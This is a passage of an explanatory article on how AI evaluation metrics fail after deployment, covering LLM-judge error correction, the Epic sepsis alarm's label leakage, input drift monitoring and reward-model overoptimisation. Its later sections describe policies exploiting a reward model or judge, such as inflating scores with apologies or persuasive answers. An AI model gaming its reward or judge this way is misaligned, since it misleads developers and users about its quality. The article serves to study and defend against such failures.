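# Stress-testing, monitoring and revising AI evaluation metrics after failures in deployment

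## How a metric comes apart from what it measures

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour into a number. Developers use these numbers to compare systems, train them and decide when to release them. What they care about is usually a quality they can't count directly, like helpfulness, safety or programming skill, so they count something that usually goes along with it, such as the share of test questions the system answers correctly or the share of users who press a thumbs-up button. This works as long as the two rise and fall together.

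An online shop might run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. The shop wants customers to get true answers that they can act on. This quality is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. There are too many conversations for staff to check each one against the order records, so the shop needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that it uses in place of the construct. It could count thumbs-up ratings, but customers may well reward a friendly answer that is wrong. It could count customers who do not write again, but some of them have given up. Suppose the shop chooses an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each answer with a written list of criteria (a rubric) and flags it if it looks bad. The metric is then the flag rate,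 the share of answers that the judge flags.

Construct validity is the degree to which such a number supports the claims people make with it. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure things like personality without any direct way to check the result. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face with ideology or democracy, and that evaluators should define a concept before they build an instrument to measure it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two threats to validity: a measure can cover too little of its construct, or it can pick up something irrelevant, such as fluency or verbosity. The shop's rubric would have the first fault if it covered returns but left out deliveries, and the second if the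 judge scored well-written answers too generously. Repeating the measurement does not solve this because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

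A metric can therefore be inaccurate from the start. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same concept should agree more closely than benchmarks for different concepts. On the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the best predictor of agreement was whether both used an LLM judge for scoring. Once the researchers took that into account, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, also tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or bad reasoning. The researchers did not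 correct for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many benchmarks at once and may explain some of the overlap with reasoning. The finding about judges is a bigger problem for the shop, because its flag rate will reflect the judge's habits as well as the chatbot's quality.

### Four ways a sound metric fails

Suppose the shop prepared well. Staff read several hundred answers, and the judge's verdicts mostly matched theirs. Four events can still cause the judge and staff to disagree more often.

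The mix of questions customers ask may change. If the shop starts selling abroad, for example, it will get questions about customs duty that hardly anyone asked before, though the right answer to any given question stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If X is the input and Y is the right output, the probabilities P(X) have changed, but P(Y|X), the relation between the two, has not. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that detects such changes, gives the example of a vehicle detector that learned from clear daytime pictures and then has to work in fog. The fog doesn't change which objects are vehicles, but the detector has seen few vehicles in fog. In the shop, covariate shift can affect both the chatbot, which may know little about customs duty, and the judge, whose verdicts on the subject nobody has checked.

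The right answers may also change, as when the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen. Customers ask the same questions as before, but someone who bought shoes three weeks ago can no longer return them. P(X) stays the same while P(Y|X) changes, which is called concept drift. If the rubric still contains the thirty-day rule, the judge will pass answers that are now wrong, and when an engineer corrects the chatbot, the judge will flag the correct answers and the flag rate will rise.

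Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to validate a model or metric and the data it is now applied to. DataEval also describes label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before. For a judge that sorts answers into good and bad, a rise in the share of bad answers is label shift if good and bad answers still look as they did. These shifts seldom occur alone. A new return policy, for instance, will also prompt more customers to ask about returns.

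The shop's own use of the number may also cause trouble. If it trains the chatbot to draw fewer flags, or keeps whichever version draws the fewest, it runs into Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996, and a 1997 paper by Marilyn Strathern popularized it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

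In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In the regressional one, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal one, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation was observed. In the causal one, the proxy correlates with the goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a chatbot that optimises for length pads its answers without improving them. In the adversarial one, the system manipulates the proxy, as a chatbot would if it wrote answers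 that swayed the judge but did nothing for the customer.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, very large errors are more likely than equally large values of the goal, and M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. In the shop example, the answers with the highest grades would then get worse as their grades improved. A sample of ordinary answers may not reveal this, because the reversal happens only at the top.

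Finally, the measuring instrument may change. The company that supplies the judge model may replace it with a newer version, or someone at the shop may reword the rubric, so that an answer that passed in March is flagged in April. This is judge drift. On a chart of the flag rate, it can look identical to system drift, which is a change in the quality of the chatbot itself.

### What a stress test shows, and what only monitoring shows

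A stress test tries the metric on inputs chosen to make its score diverge from what it is meant to measure. Before launch, the shop's staff can write answers that are wrong but warm and confident, right but curt, right but padded to three times their length, or based on a policy the shop has dropped. The staff know the correct verdict for each answer, so a different verdict from the judge reveals an error and usually its cause. They can also test for Goodhart's law by generating a hundred answers to one question and reading the one the judge grades highest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) argues that estimates from LLM judges need this sort of trial before anyone uses them to support a scientific claim. To estimate the judge's error rate on ordinary traffic, the shop also needs a random sample of real answers with human labels, because the staff chose the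 stress-test cases for their difficulty.

A stress test also covers only the failures that somebody thought of, so it can't include questions that customers have yet to ask or a judge model that its supplier has yet to release. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 136 works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, describe monitoring as an extension of testing into actual use, needed because no team can assess every scenario beforehand. They say its main handicap is that the true labels are often missing at runtime. Teams therefore watch for drift in the model's inputs or predictions, which is also only a proxy for how well the model is doing.

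A drift detector runs a statistical test of whether this week's questions come from the same distribution as a reference sample. It has a good chance of catching the customs questions if there are enough of them, but DataEval warns that a batch can pass when it contains too few anomalies to affect the test. The detector will miss the shorter return period because the questions themselves haven't changed. One alternative is to track how confident a model is in its outputs. This ignores changes that make no difference to the model, but it misses every case in which the model is certain and wrong. To notice that the right answers have changed, the shop needs people who know the new policy to read a sample of live conversations.

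### Reading a flag rate

A flag rate can mislead even when nothing has drifted. Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). In a normal week, 20 of every 1,000 answers are bad. The judge flags 16 of those and 49 of the 980 good answers, so the flag rate is 6.5% and about three-quarters of the flags are on good answers.

Now suppose the chatbot gets worse, and 100 of every 1,000 answers are bad. The judge flags 80 of the bad answers and 45 of the 900 good ones, for a total of 125, or 12.5%. Bad answers have become five times as common, but the flag rate has not quite doubled.

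The wrong flags put a floor of nearly 5% under both readings, and one can take it out again. The flag rate equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), where the true rate is the share of answers that really are bad. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a more readable version, which subtracts the wrong-flag rate from the flag rate and divides the result by the judge's hit rate minus its wrong-flag rate. That gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2% for the normal week and 7.5 / 75 = 10% for the bad week.

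The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and small samples make the corrected rate imprecise. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers leave a 95% margin of about five and a half percentage points around the corrected 2%, however many live answers the judge grades. With 2,000 good answers in the sample, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues also show that the estimate is still right on average under label shift, even when the share of bad answers in the labelled sample is very different from the share in live traffic. This holds only if the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same as when the shop measured them.

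Judge drift breaks that condition. Suppose the supplier updates the judge so that it wrongly flags 10% of good answers, while the chatbot still gives 2% bad answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, the judge now flags 16 bad ones and 98 good ones, or 11.4%. With the old error rates, the formula turns this into an estimate of 8.5% bad answers instead of 2%.

| | Bad answers | Wrong flags on good answers | Flag rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
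|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 2% | 5% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Chatbot gets worse | 10% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Judge changes | 2% | 10% | 11.4% | 8.5% |

Anyone who watched the corrected series would conclude that bad answers had more than quadrupled. The correction also made the error larger. The raw flag rate rose by 4.9 points and the corrected rate by 6.5, because dividing by 0.75 magnifies every change in the raw rate, including one caused by a change in the judge. A less accurate judge gives a smaller divisor, which magnifies the change more.

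Fiedler found a much larger error of this type in real data. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, with Mistral Large judging both. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A method that used human labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, roughly three times the true lead.

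The shop can check its judge by rerunning it on an anchor set, a collection of answers and human labels that stays fixed. This would expose the supplier's update, because wrong flags on those answers would have doubled. But if the shop replaces the chatbot's model and keeps the same judge, the anchor answers will get the same grades as before, even though the judge may be making quite different mistakes on the new chatbot's answers. The shop could detect those mistakes only by having people label the new answers.

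## The Epic sepsis alarm: good scores that did not carry over to new hospitals

The online shop could settle a doubtful grade by asking its staff whether the answer was right. Before a hospital can judge whether a sepsis alarm was right, it must decide what counts as sepsis and at what hour it began, and experts disagree about both.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients tend to do better the sooner they get antibiotics and fluids, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

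In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospitals the software that holds their patient records, released a model meant to give that warning, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, including antibiotics, and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. The weights are fixed after training, when the penalty keeps them small to make the model less likely to fit accidents of the training data. The model recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes during the stay. Epic developed it on pooled records from three health care organisations, covering about 405,000 patient encounters according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

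A hospital turns the score into an alarm by choosing a threshold. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, an alert prompts staff to reassess the patient and consider tests or treatment. If most alerts are false, staff stop paying attention to them.

Michigan was not one of Epic's three organisations, so researchers could use its patient data for an external validation, a test of the model on data from somewhere new. Andrew Wong and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

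Their main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. When a model produces many scores per stay, researchers usually take the highest one before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis.

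Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the threshold of 6, the alarm caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. In round numbers, it flagged 7,000 stays, of which 840 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,700 cases.

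Part of the gap comes from differences between hospitals. A later study of the first version covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the first version silently at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures fall inside that range, so they could have been accurate for the hospitals that supplied them and still been a poor guide to the model's performance at Michigan.

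### How timing and labels raised the score

Kamran and colleagues looked at another possible cause, also at Michigan. They used 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, and sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). These stays overlap in time with those of the 2021 study, so the two results are not independent. They kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the time after which they stopped counting the model's scores.

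| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row shows the usual way to test such a model, which counts only scores from before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. But doctors often act before then. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which Kamran and colleagues took as signs that someone suspected sepsis. When the researchers excluded scores from after those orders, the AUC fell slightly below 0.5, the value for random guessing. An alert was then right about 5% of the time, roughly the same as flagging patients at random.

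Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, the model's score jumps from 3 to 9 at 10:20, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 11:00. By the usual test, the model has predicted sepsis forty minutes ahead, but the doctor has learned nothing from it. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has got into the model's inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in *Becker's Hospital Review*. The article gives the lowest accuracy as 53%, which is the AUC for scores before a blood culture order. The 0.47 is for scores before any of the four kinds of order.

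Leakage may not account for the whole fall. An early cut-off also gives the model fewer test results, and a patient whose record stops after three hours has had fewer chances to reach a high score than one who stayed for a week.

Epic's labels, the records of who had sepsis and when, favoured the model in a similar way. According to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by what clinicians did. Hospitals bill for sepsis when staff have recognised it, so patients whose sepsis everyone missed count as not having it, although an alarm would have helped them most. Because onset is dated by the clinicians' response, the model gets credit for predicting when doctors will act, and some of its inputs record what they are already doing.

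The hospital's construct was early warning, but the AUC measured agreement with doctors who had often already noticed the sepsis. This mismatch did not require anyone to optimise against the metric. A simple stress test would have revealed it before release, because the times of the doctors' orders were in the same records as the scores.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich reported that Epic disputed the 2021 study. One of the Michigan researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis. After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told *Becker's* that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its positive effect on patients.

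This answer is reasonable in principle, because an alarm with a mediocre AUC can still save lives if it sends a nurse to the right bed sooner, which the AUC doesn't measure. But the evidence for it is thin. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. That study found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after a hospital switched the alerts on than before. But it also identified sepsis by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

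Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a definition that doctors developed for clinical research and that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

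The largest test of the second version so far, by Wong and colleagues, covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had tuned the model on its own records. The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
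|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The right threshold varies so much between hospitals that Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is over three times as common. Unlike the AUC, the share of correct alerts depends on how common the disease is, and it better reflects how nurses experience the alarm.

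The last column depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because the early scores are unstable. The study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. If they are counted as misses, the alarm at Michigan caught about 42% of all sepsis cases. Many of these patients may have arrived so obviously ill that nobody needed an alarm, but a hospital that reads the 60% figure should know that it excludes them.

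Wong and colleagues also repeated the stress test that the first version had failed. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the new version caught, the alarm came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is the best evidence that Epic fixed a real problem. It also suggests that short records alone do not lower a model's AUC to 0.47.

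Dutta and colleagues got more mixed results at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where they ran a locally trained second version on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing the scores to staff. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they excluded scores from after treatment began, which is true for most of their comparisons. But by the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure, which summarises how often alerts are right across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second version, like the first, uses medication as an input, so a hospital has good reason to repeat this test on its own patients.

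The same study shows most clearly how much a score depends on the label. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three definitions of sepsis that American hospitals already use. Under Sepsis-3, there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. Under the definition based on SEP-1, which the government uses to assess the quality of hospital care, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. Under the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition that looks for sustained antibiotic treatment, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85. The model therefore had its highest AUC on a definition it had not been trained on. Sepsis-3 ranked first on the statistic that summarizes how often alerts are right. A supplier free to choose both the definition and the statistic could advertise quite different numbers for the same model.

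The results depend even more on whether researchers count one score per stay or one per hour. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine. Counting one score per stay, they got an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. They then took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

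Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased in the model's favour. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which leaves less time for a false alarm. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour limit, and they say that neither method is right for every purpose. The four-system study also scored individual predictions, over a twelve-hour horizon, and its AUCs fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85. Local tuning may explain some of the difference.

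Hospitals often mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off to reduce the alert burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this but warn that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that false alarms early in a stay silenced later alarms that would have been correct.

Any test that runs while the alarm is live has a further problem. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps create the label that counts the alert as correct. The researchers acknowledge this and note that recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. The silent run at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem. Neither a live nor a silent test can count patients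 with sepsis whom nobody treated, because the label requires treatment.

### Watching the inputs while the labels are missing

All of these studies looked back at finished hospital stays. A hospital running the alarm doesn't yet know which patients will turn out to have sepsis, so it has to notice problems with the alarm in other ways. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

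Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression held elsewhere. They compared the first version's alerts in the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and counting no more than one alert per patient per day. On an average day three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert, compared with 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after it.

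Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. That alone could have raised the alert rate to only 14%, the rate if the same 953 alerts had come from the smaller number of patients. But the number of alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%, so the model must have scored the patients who were there as sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether they had sepsis. A count of alerts, like the shop's flag rate, includes both true cases and mistakes.

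Instead of counting alerts, a hospital can compare the data going into the model with a reference sample from a period when the model worked. One statistic for this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose that five patients in the reference period had heart rates of 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110 beats per minute, and that five patients this week have 75, 85, 95, 110 and 135. Pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The gaps are 5, 5, 5, 10 and 25, and their average, 10 beats per minute, is the distance. For distributions of any size the formula is

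W₁(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |F_μ⁻¹(u) − F_ν⁻¹(u)| du

where μ is the reference distribution, ν is the current one, and F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the readings lies.

The shift with the largest distance is not always the most harmful, so it may not be the one to investigate first. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) found this in *Severe but Harmless*, which studied time-series forecasters rather than medical alarms. They used two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, to predict the next readings of road-traffic sensors, and measured nine shifts in three datasets, such as the change from weekdays to weekends. Forecasts stayed as good or improved in seven of the nine. In the LargeST-SD dataset, the change from peak to off-peak hours had the largest distance, 142 vehicles per 15 minutes, and both models' errors fell by about a third. The change to weekends had the smallest distance,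 55, but errors rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM.

Across the nine shifts, the correlation between distance and harm was −0.47. With so few cases this could easily be chance (p = 0.20), and adjusting for some periods being easier to forecast than others removed it. Distance therefore did not rank the shifts by harm, but this does not mean that big shifts are safe. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference in means did no better.

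Bishi and colleagues' explanation is that both models standardise the recent readings before making a forecast, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then convert the result back. Adding b to every reading therefore adds b to the forecast and leaves the error unchanged, however large b is, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is |b|.

The first Epic model doesn't standardise each patient's readings in this way, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but a simpler version of the problem does. In a logistic regression, a rise of b in one input changes the total by b times that input's weight. The distance is |b| whatever the weight, even if the weight is close to zero and the shift has almost no effect. Suppose instead that the hospital buys thermometers that read one degree too high for everybody. If the model gives temperature a positive weight, every patient's total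 rises by the same amount and more patients cross the threshold. The AUC doesn't change, because the patients stay in the same order. The nurses would notice this failure within a day, and the distance would show it, but a validation study that reported only the AUC would miss it.

Detecting a shift in the inputs also doesn't show what caused it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can drop because people listen less, or because a failed link between two tables has filled the column with zeros. A common way to estimate accuracy without new labels is to give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble current ones. When listeners really had changed,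 this method's estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01 on average. When the link had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, a larger error than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

The method assumes that the same inputs still indicate the same risk. COVID-19 probably broke that assumption too, since a patient with fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen in April 2020 was much less likely to have a bacterial infection than a similar patient a year earlier. Reweighting old cases could not have revealed this change.

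A hospital eventually gets sepsis labels and can use them to check the alarm. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each week of their study and found no drift over five and a half months. They derived the labels automatically from cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure in the records, which makes a weekly check practical. But the labels would change if doctors began to prescribe antibiotics more freely, so physicians would still need to read a sample of the charts.

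## Optimising against a reward model until it fails

Epic's alarm had to assess unfamiliar patients because hospitals differ from one another. When developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, the training itself changes what the chatbot writes, so the reward model then has to score unfamiliar answers.

Suppose the online shop wants to train its chatbot on the opinions of its staff. Training takes far more answers than they could read, so they judge a few thousand pairs, and the shop trains a reward model to predict what they would say about the rest. For each question, staff read two answers and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives every answer a single score, r. In the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the probability that staff choose answer A over answer B depends on the difference between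 the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model's probability that staff will choose A is 73%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the option staff chose, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. Because only differences between scores count, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2 means little by itself.

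The shop can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the customer gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the shop changes the chatbot's weights in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely, often using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy.

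The staff compared answers that the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning began. If one in a thousand contained a long apology, the reward model had almost no evidence about apologies, and a mistake about them would barely affect its accuracy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common because they score well, and after enough steps most answers may contain an apology. The optimiser has then caused a distribution shift towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the original data do not guarantee that a reward model will behave well on the optimised policy's answers.

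### The experiment with a gold model

To find out when the score stops tracking quality, the shop would need fresh verdicts from staff at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

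They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer y that the new policy gives to a question x, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and average over answers:

KL = average of log( π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

If every answer the policy now gives is ten times as likely as it used to be, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers worked with the square root, d = √KL, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

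- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and is based on the assumption that the proxy score rises by 1 for every unit of d.

| Distance d | Answers per question (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
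|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5. At that point customers would get answers no better than the original chatbot's, although the proxy score would be higher than at any smaller d. With these values, best-of-n sampling would not get that far in practice, because it would require 200 billion answers to each question. The researchers went up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve.

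Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and is back to its starting value at d = 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

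Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a developer can't assume that an amount of divergence that is safe for one method is safe for the other. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still comes with half a point of true reward on average. The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces answers outside the range the reward model was trained on.

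Larger reward models withstood optimisation better, with b falling smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. The larger policy started better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

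### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and his colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons can only reveal that an answer is good if the answer appears in one of them, and M comparisons contain at most 2M answers. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean on average, which grows very slowly with N. The policy can't gain more than its KL budget K allows either, so

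gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

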